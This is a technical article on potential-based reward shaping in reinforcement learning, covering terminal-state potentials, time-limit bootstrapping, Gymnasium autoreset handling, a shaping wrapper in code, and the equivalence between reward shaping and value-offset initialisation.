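Grześ's 2010 thesis proposed leaving out the shaping term on the final move instead. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the high potentials can occur one step earlier. Suppose the agent reaches g1 through a state of potential 1,000 and g2 through a state of potential 10. With γ = 0.9 and no shaping on the last move, the route to g1 returns 900 and the route to g2 returns 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. With a terminal potential of 0, the last moves have shaping terms of −1,000 and −10. The routes then return 900 − 900 = 0 and 9 + 0.9 × 90 = 90, the same as without shaping.

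The 1999 theorem does not settle what potential a terminal state should have. According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues dealt with the shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, but not with the goal's potential, which affects the reward for moving into that state. Bahrpeyma also treats the zero terminal potential as a later addition to the theorem.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a method that keeps improving its potential during training. It states that when episodes are finite, the only requirement is that the potential be zero at all terminal states. Bahrpeyma points out that learning does not guarantee this, so the code has to set the potential to zero at those states.

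Grześ shows that, without discounting, every goal may have the same non-zero potential C, because each episode that reaches a goal gains exactly C. With γ below 1, the gain is γ^T C, which depends on the episode length T. If C = 8 and γ = 0.9, finishing the three-state task directly gains 5.83, finishing after one extra lap gains 4.25 and never finishing gains nothing. A positive C therefore rewards ending the episode sooner, even by crashing.

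The fault also affects tasks with several agents. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. The −10 outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. If the game ends at that outcome, a large enough potential there makes it an equilibrium.

### The shaping terms that a simulator leaves out

The theory treats a terminal state as an absorbing state, where the shaping terms continue for ever. If g is the absorbing state and the agent enters it at time T, the last part of the shaping sum is:

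```
moving into g:     γ^{T−1} [ γΦ(g) − Φ(s_{T−1}) ]
staying in g:      Σ γ^t [ γΦ(g) − Φ(g) ]  =  −γ^T Φ(g)      t = T, T+1, …
together:          −γ^{T−1} Φ(s_{T−1})
```

If shaping continues after the agent reaches a goal g, Φ(g) cancels out of the discounted return, whatever its value. In Grześ's example with γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering g1 and then −100 on every later step, and those penalties have a discounted sum of −900. A simulator stops at g1, so the agent collects the 900 but never receives the penalties. Setting Φ(g) = 0 on the last move corrects this by giving the agent the sum of the 900 and the discounted penalties, which is 0, in a single step.

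With γ = 1, each step in the absorbing state has a shaping term of Φ(g) − Φ(g) = 0, so the goal's potential stays in the return. The undiscounted case therefore needs an explicit condition on Φ(g).

The terminal rule can give an agent a positive shaping reward for failing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that if all potentials are zero or negative, a step from s into any terminal state has a shaping term of −Φ(s), which is zero or positive. In their navigation tasks, this includes falling into lava. The bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, because reaching the goal earns the same total from shaping, but it may lead to more deaths early in training. Removing the bonus only for lava would break the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

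### Keep the last potential only if the learner bootstraps

Grześ sets the potential to 0 at the end of every trajectory, including those that stop after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to 0 at the goal and in lava, but at their limit of 324 steps they compute it as for any other state. Either choice can be right, depending on what the learner does with the last state.

Call the last state s′ and the state before it s. Let r be the processed base reward for the last move, and V(s′) the value of s′ in the unshaped task. The matching value under shaping is V(s′) − Φ(s′). A learner that bootstraps at the cut-off adds γ times this value to the last reward, and a learner that does not bootstrap adds nothing. Either way, the correct shaped target for s is the unshaped target minus Φ(s). There are four combinations:

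```
Φ kept, bootstrap:       r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( V(s′) − Φ(s′) )  =  r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)
Φ zeroed, no bootstrap:  r − Φ(s)
Φ zeroed, bootstrap:     r − Φ(s) + γ( V(s′) − Φ(s′) )           =  r + γV(s′) − Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)
Φ kept, no bootstrap:    r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Suppose a time limit stops the three-state task just as the agent moves from s1 to s2. For that transition, r = 0, Φ(s1) = 5, Φ(s2) = 8 and V(s2) = 10, so the value of s2 under shaping is 10 − 8 = 2.

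| Potential of the last state | Does the learner bootstrap? | Target the code computes | Correct target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | No | −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | Yes | −5 + 0.9 × 2 = −3.2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | −7.2 |
| Kept | No | 2.2 | 0 − 5 = −5 | +7.2 |

The update target must include both the potential and the value of the last state, or neither. Grześ assumes that the value of the last state is zero, so his rule of setting its potential to zero is correct for the learners he considers. Applying the rule to a learner that bootstraps at time limits adds an error of −γΦ(s′) to the target at those steps.

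If the code keeps the potential at the time limit but doesn't bootstrap, it rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Suppose the agent is in s2 with one step left and can either finish, for a reward of 4, or wait. Without shaping, finishing is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0. If the code keeps Φ(s2) = 8 at the deadline, finishing is worth 4 − 8 = −4 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8, so the agent learns to wait. This is the same problem as in Grześ's example, with the timed-out state in place of the worthless goal.

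Zeroing the potential while still bootstrapping has the opposite effect and pushes the agent away from promising states. The error accumulates even when time limits are long. Suppose a limit cuts off one step in 1,000, γ is 0.99, and the agent stays where the potential is 8 and does not observe the time. Each cut-off lowers a target by 7.92, an average of about 0.0079 per step. Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier estimates, where it adds up to 0.0079/0.01, or about 0.79. At a potential of 2, the same fault lowers the estimates by about 0.20. Negative potentials reverse the sign of the error, so the fault raises the value of states far from the goal.

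A batch of experience can end in the middle of an episode. PPO typically collects a fixed number of steps and then bootstraps from the states it has reached. Those states must keep their potentials. An implementer who takes "where the trajectory stops" literally would set them to zero and cause the −γΦ(s′) error at the end of every batch.

### Does the time limit belong to the task?

A time limit can be a real deadline or a convenience for the programmer. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends treating the two cases differently.

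If the deadline is part of the task, running out of time is a termination, so the learner shouldn't bootstrap and the last potential should be 0. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, because the best action in a given position depends on it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, giving the agent this information significantly improved PPO's performance on tasks with a deadline. Gymnasium's TimeAwareObservation wrapper adds the elapsed time to the observation.

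Once time is part of the state, s2 with no time left and s2 with ten steps left are different states, so the first can have a potential of 0 and the second a potential of 8. Grześ likewise allows a state to keep its usual potential in one trajectory and have a potential of 0 in another that ends there. The cleanest implementation has the simulator report the deadline as a termination, so that the shaping code and the learner treat it the same way.

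If the time limit exists only to give the agent fresh starting points, reaching it is a truncation. The task would have continued, so the learner should bootstrap from the last state's value, and the shaping term should keep that state's potential. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* calls this use of the last state's value partial-episode bootstrapping. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

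If a learner never bootstraps at a truncation, setting the last potential to 0 keeps the shaping correct, but the target still leaves out the rewards that would have come after the cut-off. Shaping then preserves the optimal policy of a task with a time limit the agent can't observe.

Keeping the potential at a truncation also affects the logs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, at their time limit, the discounted shaping sum differs from −Φ(s_0) by at most γ^324, about 0.04, times the largest absolute potential. This difference is small because it is discounted back to the start of the episode. In the final step's target, however, the same potential is multiplied only by γ, about 0.99 in their setting, so a learner that fails to bootstrap there gets almost the full error.

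Adding a constant c to all non-terminal potentials lowers the shaped return by c if the episode terminates and by c(1 − γ^T) if a time limit cuts it off after T steps. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the second reduction is only 0.63c. Logged shaped returns are therefore not comparable between terminated and truncated episodes, even when the learner handles both correctly.

### Automatic resets

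Training programs often run many copies of a simulator at once. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that waiting for every copy to finish before resetting them all is very inefficient when episodes differ in length, so most programs reset each copy as soon as its episode ends. The shaping code then has to find the true last observation, which may not be the one the simulator returns.

Since version 1.1, Gymnasium's built-in tools have supported three ways of resetting, which Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes with sample training code for each:

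| Reset mode | Observation returned when the episode ends | Where the true last observation is | What the shaping code must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step (default) | Last of the old episode | In the returned observations | Add no shaping on the following call |
| Same-step | First of the new episode | In `info["final_obs"]` | Compute Φ(s′) from `final_obs` |
| Disabled | Last of the old episode | In the returned observations | Refresh its stored potentials when the program calls `reset` |

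In next-step mode, the call after an episode ends ignores the agent's action, resets the simulator and returns the first observation of the new episode. The Gymnasium source sets the reward to 0 and both end flags to false, so the call looks like an ordinary move from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. If the old episode stopped at s2 and the new one starts at s0, a wrapper that doesn't check for resets adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2. A real move from s2 to s0 gets the same shaping reward, so the error doesn't stand out in a log.

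The learner has to discard this artificial transition even without shaping. Towers's sample code leaves it out of the replay buffer, which stores past transitions for reuse. A program that learns from consecutive steps can mask the error for that step instead. *The Value of Autoresetting* gives sample code for PPO, but anyone copying it should check the mask, because the code inverts the end-of-episode flag for every step of a batch except the first.

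Even if the learner discards the transition, a reward normaliser or episode logger outside the shaping wrapper will still process the −6.2, so it is safer for the wrapper to add 0 on that call.

In same-step mode every call gives a real transition, but when an episode ends, the returned observation belongs to the new episode. If a time limit stops the agent as it moves from s1 to s2, a wrapper that uses the returned observation computes 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 instead of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The fault appears only at truncations, because at a termination the code uses 0 as the next potential and ignores the observation. A test in which every episode reaches the goal will miss it.

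A learner that bootstraps must also take its value estimate from `final_obs`. If both the shaping and the bootstrap use the new episode's first state, the two wrong potentials cancel. The target then equals the target of an unshaped learner with the same bug, minus Φ(s), so comparing shaped and unshaped training can't reveal the bug.

Observation wrappers can also make the last potential wrong. Towers notes that several of the wrappers in Gymnasium 1.1 do not support same-step mode because they would leave `final_obs` untransformed. A custom wrapper that divides observations by 10 could also leave `final_obs` unscaled, and the shaping code would then compute the last potential from numbers ten times too large.

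Some projects don't let the user choose the mode. The robot simulator ManiSkill always uses same-step mode, according to *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*. Gymnasium versions before 1.0 did too, but stored the last observation under `final_observation`. According to the Gymnasium source, vector environments should declare their mode in `metadata["autoreset_mode"]`, and Gymnasium's NormalizeReward assumes next-step mode if the entry is missing. A shaping wrapper that made the same assumption in a same-step environment would omit the shaping term on the first real move of every new episode. Shaping code should therefore read the mode from the metadata and stop with an error if it is missing.

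### Potentials that survive a reset

A wrapper that stores Φ(s′) for use as the next step's Φ(s) has to replace the stored value with the new starting state's potential when the simulator resets. If a time limit stops an episode at s2 and the wrapper keeps Φ(s2) = 8, the next episode's move from s0 to s1 gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5 instead of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If the previous episode terminated and the wrapper kept the terminal potential of 0, the same move gets 4.5.

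These errors do not depend on the agent's first action, so they seldom change its choice. But they make the first reward depend on how an earlier episode ended, which the agent cannot observe, and they add noise to learning.

A similar problem occurs in disabled mode, where the program resets only the finished copies by passing `reset_mask`, a list of true and false values. On any reset, NormalizeReward clears its running totals for all copies, including those in the middle of an episode. A shaping wrapper modelled on it would clear all the stored potentials, so a copy about to move from s1 to s2 would get a shaping reward of 0.9 × 8 − 0 = 7.2 instead of 2.2.

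Recomputing the potentials from the observations that `reset` returns fixes this. Gymnasium returns observations for every copy, including those still running, so a fixed potential function gives the running copies the same values as before. A wrapper that needs the mask must read it before calling the inner `reset`, because Gymnasium removes the mask from the options during the call.

Storing the previous observation instead of its potential is risky. With `copy=False`, Gymnasium's SyncVectorEnv reuses one array for all its observations, so the next step overwrites the stored observation. The code then computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s′). For the move from s0 to s1, this makes the shaping term −0.5 instead of 2.5. With positive potentials, every ordinary step becomes a penalty that grows with the potential of the state reached.

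### When there is only one "done" flag

Older interfaces often combine termination and truncation in a single flag called `done`. ShapedRewardNet in the imitation library receives this flag along with the state, action and next state. The library's documentation describes `done` as an "End-of-episode (terminal state) indicator" for some methods and as a "flag for whether the episode is over" for others. The two descriptions agree only if no time limit cuts an episode short.

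Calling the wrapper twice on the same transition, once with `done` false and once with it true, shows how a given version treats the flag. The test requires a nonzero Φ(s′) and a base reward network that ignores `done`, as imitation's BasicRewardNet does by default. If the output changes by −γΦ(s′) when `done` becomes true, the wrapper zeroes the last potential whenever the flag is true. The program should then pass `terminated` alone if its learner bootstraps at time limits, and `terminated or truncated` if it does not. If the output stays the same, the wrapper ignores the flag, and the program has to subtract γΦ(s′) itself on the steps where the potential should be 0.

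### A corrected wrapper

Gymnasium's ready-made base class for reward wrappers passes only the rewards to the user's function. A shaping wrapper also needs the observations and end flags, so it has to extend the more general VectorWrapper. This sketch is for observations that are plain arrays:

```
class PotentialShaping(VectorWrapper):

    def __init__(self, env, potential, gamma, bootstraps_at_limit=True):
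        super().__init__(env)
        self.mode = env.metadata["autoreset_mode"]      # stop if it is missing
        self.potential = potential
        self.gamma = gamma                              # the learner's discount factor
        self.bootstraps = bootstraps_at_limit
        self.was_over = np.zeros(env.num_envs, dtype=bool)

    def reset(self, *, seed=None, options=None):
        mask = (options or {}).get("reset_mask")        # read before the inner call
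        obs, info = self.env.reset(seed=seed, options=options)
        self.phi = np.array(self.potential(obs), dtype=float)
        if mask is None:
            self.was_over[:] = False
        else:
            self.was_over[mask] = False
        return obs, info

    def step(self, actions):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(actions)
        over = terminated | truncated

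        phi_start = np.array(self.potential(obs), dtype=float)  # for the next step
        phi_end = phi_start.copy()                              # for this step
        if self.mode == AutoresetMode.SAME_STEP:
            for i in np.flatnonzero(over):
                last = info["final_obs"][i]
                phi_end[i] = self.potential(last[None])[0]

        ends = terminated if self.bootstraps else over
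        phi_end[ends] = 0.0

        shaping = self.gamma * phi_end - self.phi
        if self.mode == AutoresetMode.NEXT_STEP:
            shaping[self.was_over] = 0.0                # the call that only resets

        self.phi = phi_start
        self.was_over = over
        return obs, reward + shaping, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper keeps two potentials for each copy of the environment. `phi_end` is the potential at the end of the current step, and `phi_start` is the potential at the start of the next. They differ whenever a termination or an automatic reset comes between them. If a step both terminates and truncates an episode, termination takes precedence and `phi_end` is 0.

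The setting `bootstraps_at_limit` has to match whether the learner bootstraps at the time limit, and the wrapper cannot check this. The learner still has to discard the reset transitions in next-step mode and take its bootstrap values from `final_obs` in same-step mode.

A short run with a fixed sequence of actions tests most of these paths. If a time limit stops the three-state task at s2 after two steps and the next episode begins at s0, the wrapper should add 2.5, 2.2, 0 and 2.5 in next-step mode, and 2.5, 2.2 and 2.5 in same-step mode. If the learner does not bootstrap at time limits, the wrapper should add −5 instead of 2.2 in both modes.

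## Putting the potential into the value function instead of the reward

Shaping the reward takes a carefully configured wrapper in the right place. Leaving the reward unchanged and adding the potential to the learner's value estimates avoids much of this work. This means choosing different starting values if the learner uses a table, or adding a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output if it uses a neural network.

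### Two learners that make the same updates

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners. The shaped learner starts with a table of values Q0(s, a) and receives a shaping term with every reward. The initialised learner starts with Q0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the base reward. After each experience, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, both apply the usual Q-learning update:

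```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
```

α is the learning rate, and the bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. For the shaped learner, r includes the shaping term. By the theorem, if both learners see the same sequence of experiences, corresponding entries in their tables change by the same amount.

The proof is by induction on the number of experiences. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry since the start of learning. Before any experience, Δ is 0 everywhere in both tables. Now suppose that the two tables have the same Δ after some number of experiences. The next experience produces these errors:

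```
shaped:       r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q0(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′) ]  −  [ Q0(s,a) + Δ(s,a) ]
initialised:  r + γ max [ Q0(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′) ]  −  [ Q0(s,a) + Φ(s) + Δ(s,a) ]
```

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can take it outside the maximum, where multiplying by the discount factor gives γΦ(s′). The lower line then equals the upper one. Both learners add α times the same error to the same entry, so Δ is still the same in both tables.

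Four updates on the three-state task show this with numbers. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and Q0 = 0, so the initialised learner starts with 2 at s0, 5 at s1 and 8 for both actions at s2:

| Move | Error of the shaped learner | Its new value | Error of the initialised learner | Its new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 3.25 |
| s1 to s2 | 2.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 6.1 |
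| s2 to the end | (10 − 8) − 0 = 2 | 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 9 |
| s0 to s1 again | 2.5 + 0.9 × 1.1 − 1.25 = 2.24 | 2.37 | 0.9 × 6.1 − 3.25 = 2.24 | 4.37 |

The two learners' Q-values differ by 2 at s0, 5 at s1 and 8 at s2, before and after every update. With enough training, the shaped learner's table approaches Q* − Φ and the initialised learner's approaches Q*, so only the initialised learner's values directly estimate returns in the real task.

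Wiewiora says the result extends to Sarsa, other temporal-difference methods, and versions with eligibility traces. Sarsa bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next, and eligibility traces spread each error over recently visited states.

### When the two learners also act alike

The two learners' tables hold different Q-values, so equal updates alone don't guarantee equal behaviour. Wiewiora's second theorem covers policies whose action probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between that state's Q-values. The initialised learner's extra Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't change those differences. With such a policy, both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities, given the same past experiences.

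Most common policies choose actions with the same probabilities when Φ(s) is added to every Q-value in state s. A greedy policy picks the action with the largest Q-value, which is still the largest after the addition. An ε-greedy policy does the same, except that it picks a random action with probability ε. A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Adding Φ(s) multiplies all these weights by e^Φ(s), which cancels when the weights are normalised. After the four updates, the Q-values for finishing and returning at s2 are 1 and 0 for the shaped learner and 9 and 8 for the initialised one, so a softmax policy finishes with probability 0.73 in both cases.

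A policy that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values would not qualify, because it would finish with probability 1 under the shaped table and 9/17, or about 0.53, under the other. A rule such as "accept any action worth more than 5" also fails, because its choices can differ between the two tables.

Together, the two theorems imply that the two learners are equally likely to produce any given training history. If they also draw the same random numbers, they take the same actions, so running them side by side is a useful test.

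### What the equivalence requires

The two learners must use the same learning rate, and the potential must stay fixed throughout training. If the shaped learner uses α = 0.5 and the initialised one uses α = 0.1, the first move from s0 to s1 raises their values by 1.25 and 0.25 respectively, and the gap at s0 is no longer 2.

Wiewiora's note doesn't discuss terminal states, but the proof needs a rule for them. Nothing follows a terminal state, so both learners must give it a value of 0. Since the potential acts as an initial Q-value, Müller and Kudenko conclude from this that the potential of a terminal state must also be 0.

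A program can break the rule by filling the whole table with Φ, including the terminal entries. If a terminal state gets a value of 8 and the update uses it, the target for finishing becomes 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2. Wrong initial values in other states fade as the agent learns, but this one stays because the agent never acts in a terminal state and so never updates its entry.

The shaped learner's own starting values also matter, since the equivalent unshaped learner starts from Q0 + Φ. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the optimal values V*. With Q0 = 0 it converged quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. With Q0 = −1 or Q0 = 1 it did not converge within 100,000 steps. The equivalent unshaped learners in those two cases started 1 below or 1 above V* in every state, an error as large as the task's only reward.

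Wiewiora draws a similar lesson from earlier work on initial Q-values. The time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the Q-values start below their optimal values, but in deterministic tasks it grows only polynomially if they start above. The potentials 2, 5 and 8 in the example are below the true values of 8.1, 9 and 10, so a learner with Q0 = 0 starts out pessimistic even though its potentials rank the states correctly.

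### The value offset for neural networks

For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora recommends initialising the table instead of changing the reward, and leaves continuous states to future work. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, but it can learn a correction to Φ. Write f(s) for the network's output and θ for its weights. The learner then uses V(s) = f(s) + Φ(s) wherever it needs a value, and trains only θ. Its temporal-difference error is:

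```
  r + γ[ f(s′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ f(s) + Φ(s) ]        value offset, reward without shaping
= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γf(s′) − f(s)               network f alone, shaped reward
```

The lower line is the error of an ordinary learner whose network is f and whose reward includes the shaping term.

Most such learners use a semi-gradient step. They treat the target, r + γV(s′), as a fixed number and adjust the weights only to move the prediction V(s) towards it:

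```
θ ← θ + α × error × ∇V(s)        and   ∇V(s) = ∇[ f(s) + Φ(s) ] = ∇f(s)
```

∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. Φ doesn't depend on the weights, so its derivative is 0. Both learners therefore take the same step. If they start with the same weights and see the same data, their weights remain equal up to rounding. This also holds with optimisers such as Adam, because they compute each step from the gradients, and both learners have the same gradients.

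DQN and its relatives compute targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that changes only now and then. The offset has to go on both copies:

```
error = r + γ max [ f_old(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ f(s,a) + Φ(s) ]
```

Φ(s′) again moves outside the maximum, so the shaping term appears however old the copied network is. If the code adds the offset only to the current network, γΦ(s′) is missing, and the error for the move from s1 to s2 is −5 instead of 2.2 when both networks output 0.

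Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a loss of this form to encourage exploration. They trained an ensemble of Q-networks and added a different fixed random function to each one, in both the current and the target network, so that the networks' estimates would differ in unfamiliar states and lead the agent to explore them. Their functions depend on the action as well as the state, so unlike a state potential, they can change which action has the highest estimated value.

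In code, a DQN update with a value offset looks like this:

```
def q_values(net, obs, phi):
    return net(obs) + phi[:, None]                  # same shift for every action

with torch.no_grad():
    next_value = q_values(target_net, next_obs, phi_next).max(dim=1).values
    target = base + gamma * (1 - ends) * next_value

prediction = q_values(net, obs, phi).gather(1, action[:, None]).squeeze(1)
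loss = ((target - prediction) ** 2).mean()
```

`base` is the processed base reward. `ends` is 1 where the learner must not bootstrap and 0 elsewhere. The replay buffer should store `phi` and `phi_next` with each transition, computed from the raw observations so that running normalisation can't make them drift.

If Φ is a neural network, its weights must be frozen, or the optimiser will train them too. Initialising the weights and bias of f's last layer to 0 makes the initial values exactly Φ(s). The potential isn't needed once training ends, because the action that maximises f(s, a) + Φ(s) also maximises f(s, a).

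### Why pretraining the network is not the same

An alternative to adding Φ as a value offset is to train the network to output Φ before reinforcement learning begins. This works for a linear value function, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. If some weights reproduce Φ exactly, starting from them gives the same updates as the offset, because the derivative of the output doesn't depend on the weights. A table is a special case with one feature per state.

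In a deep network the derivative does depend on the weights, so a network that already encodes Φ reacts differently to the same error. Take a toy network with two weights, u and v, whose output is u × v × x, where the input x is 2, 5 or 8 in the three states. With u = v = 1, it outputs Φ. An offset learner can start the same network at u = 1 and v = 0, so that f is 0 and the values are again Φ. Both now see one move from s2 back to s0 with no reward. The error is 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2, and the learning rate is 0.01:

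| State | Value before | Pretrained network after one update | Value offset after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| s1 | 5 | 1.27 | 2.52 |
| s2 | 8 | 2.03 | 4.03 |

The error changes both weights of the pretrained network but only one weight of the offset network. In this example, the pretrained network loses about three quarters of the potential at s1, a state that the update didn't involve, while the offset learner loses half. The offset learner's Φ is unchanged, but its network has learned a negative correction that applies to all three states.

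Changes to the weights therefore don't alter a potential that is added as a value offset, but the learned correction can still generalise badly. A network that learns from shaped rewards has the same problem, because the two learners are equivalent.

If the potential is a constant c, adding it to the output has the same effect as starting the final layer's bias at c. The values and gradients are identical, so training is too, unless weight decay acts on the bias. Experiments with optimistic initial biases therefore also show how a constant potential behaves.

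In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) argue that values for actions the agent has never tried may drop after "a small amount of training", though they don't give a number of steps. They also fitted ten networks with a final bias of 3 to a few data points. Away from the data, the trained networks differed widely, and many no longer predicted high values.

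The effect on exploration varied by task. On a chain of 100 states, a DQN agent with a bonus for rarely visited states did not reliably find the goal, but setting the final bias to 1 made it perform much better. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, changing the bias barely changed how many states it visited.

Rashid and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant of 0.1, 1 or 10 from every reward, which failed on the chain at every setting. At their γ of 0.99, this acts like a constant potential of 10, 100 or 1,000, except on an episode's last step. The biases they tried were 0.1, 1 and 10, so the two methods differed greatly in scale, and the comparison on the chain can't isolate the effect of the method.

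Their own remedy keeps the optimism outside the network, as a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in a state. They add the bonus when choosing actions and when valuing the next state, but not to the prediction they are training. The bonus doesn't cancel like a potential, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't cover it.

Müller and Kudenko saw less drift in small tasks. Their untrained DQNs produced Q-values between about −1 and 1. They warn that the values of unvisited states can change at any time during training, but their results on Mountain Car suggest that these values did not change drastically in that task.

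Work on networks pretrained with recorded data suggests the same, though none of it pretrains a network on a potential. *Cal-QL* (2023) reports that value estimates were far too low after pretraining and jumped in scale when the agent began to interact with the task. Performance dropped and recovered only once the values had reached the right range. A network pretrained on a potential in the wrong units could go through the same correction. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that when training no longer included the recorded data, the network's values on that data diverged, even though the network could fit the new data.

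More recently, *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialised Q-networks on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with both starting from the same pretrained policy. Pretraining the Q-network gave little or no improvement and sometimes hurt. Where it did speed up early learning, the advantage later disappeared. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained network having learned the values of the starting policy, not the improved one. The results give reason to doubt that an advantage from the initial weights will last, but they don't show that later training erased what the network had learned in pretraining.

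### The actor-critic form

An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, using a value function, the critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the critic of the shaped task is V − Φ. An unshaped learner whose critic is f + Φ has the same temporal-difference errors as a shaped learner whose critic is f.

PPO and similar methods usually turn these errors into advantages, which estimate how much an action's return exceeds the critic's prediction. Generalised advantage estimation sums the current and later errors with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Equal errors therefore give equal advantages and the same policy update.

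On the finishing path with f = 0, both learners have errors of 2.5, 2.2 and 2. The advantage at s0 is 2.5 if λ = 0 and 2.5 + 1.98 + 1.62 = 6.1 if λ = 1. The value 6.1 is the shaped return or, for an offset critic, the base return of 8.1 minus the critic's starting value of 2.

Some PPO implementations also limit how far the critic's prediction can move from its old value in one round of training. The offset doesn't affect this limit, because Φ(s) is in both the old and new predictions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

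Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents saw only a small area around themselves, but the potential depended on their position on the whole map, so the critic had to learn V − Φ without seeing everything that determined Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the potential then supplies information the critic lacks, but that V − Φ may also be harder to learn. Their experiments did not separate the two effects. A value offset has the same problem, since f has to learn the same function. Giving Φ(s) to the critic as an extra input may help, but the network would then differ from the one in the original comparison.

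### What the code no longer has to do

With a value offset, the reward contains no shaping term, so clipping, frame skipping and running normalisation can't stop the potentials from cancelling, though they can still distort the task. Shaped and unshaped runs can use the same reward scale, which makes differences in their learning curves easier to attribute to the potential.

The learner multiplies Φ(s′) by its own discount factor, so there is no second γ to set wrongly. The last state also needs no special rule, because Φ and f are added into one value and the code keeps or drops both together. Suppose a time limit stops the three-state task as the agent moves from s1 to s2, and f(s2) has reached its correct value of 2. If the learner bootstraps, its target is 0.9 × (2 + 8) = 9. If it doesn't, the target is 0. Subtracting Φ(s1) = 5 gives targets of 4 and −5 for the network, which are the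 two correct answers from the section on time limits.

When the environment resets automatically, the learner must still take both f(s′) and Φ(s′) from the episode's true last observation, which it needs for bootstrapping anyway.

Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, use an offset of this kind in planning. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how many events separate a state from the goal. They train a network to learn a correction to an existing heuristic rather than a new heuristic, because they argue that the correction is a more regular function to learn.

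That depends on how well the heuristic fits. In the three-state task, the true values are 8.1, 9 and 10 and the potentials are 2, 5 and 8, so the corrections are 6.1, 4 and 2. The corrections vary more than the true values because the potential rises by 3 per step and the true value by only about 1. Potentials of 7, 8 and 9 would leave corrections of 1.1, 1 and 1.

Brugnara and colleagues also use the heuristic to estimate the value of the last state when they have to cut an episode short. In the notation used here, they bootstrap from Φ(s′) without f(s′). For the cut-off at s2, the target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 9. The error is γ times the gap between the potential and the true value, so this shortcut is reasonable only when the potential is a good estimate of the value.

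### Where the equality breaks

As with reward shaping, the potential must be in the same units as the processed reward. If the reward for finishing is clipped to 1, the network has to learn corrections of −1.19, −4.1 and −7 when the potentials are 2, 5 and 8, but only 0.61, 0.4 and 0.2 when the potentials are a tenth as large.

Converting a planning heuristic into the units of the value function can take more than multiplying by a constant. If every step has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, a state h steps from the goal has a value of −h, so the negated heuristic is a suitable offset. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps away has a value of about −63.4, not −100. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) notes that even a perfect heuristic then needs a correction, and proposes using its discounted value as the potential. Brugnara and colleagues also consider a task with a reward of 1 at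 the goal, where a state d steps away has a value of γ^(d−1), so a raw step count is again in the wrong units.

Bounds on the value function can also break the equality. The tabular algorithm in Rashid and colleagues' paper caps the value of the next state at the largest possible return. A shaped learner applies the cap to f, while an offset learner applies it to f + Φ. With a cap of 10, f(s2) = 4 and Φ(s2) = 8, the shaped learner keeps its estimate of 4, and the offset learner cuts the total from 12 to 10. Capping f + Φ makes more sense, because the cap describes returns in the real task. A network whose output can't be negative raises the same issue. It may suit V in a task without penalties, but V − Φ is negative wherever Φ exceeds V.

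A network's output may go through a function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Adding Φ before this function makes the gradient depend on Φ, so the updates no longer match those of a shaped learner. Adding Φ after it preserves the match, but only if the corrections the network needs to learn fit inside that range.

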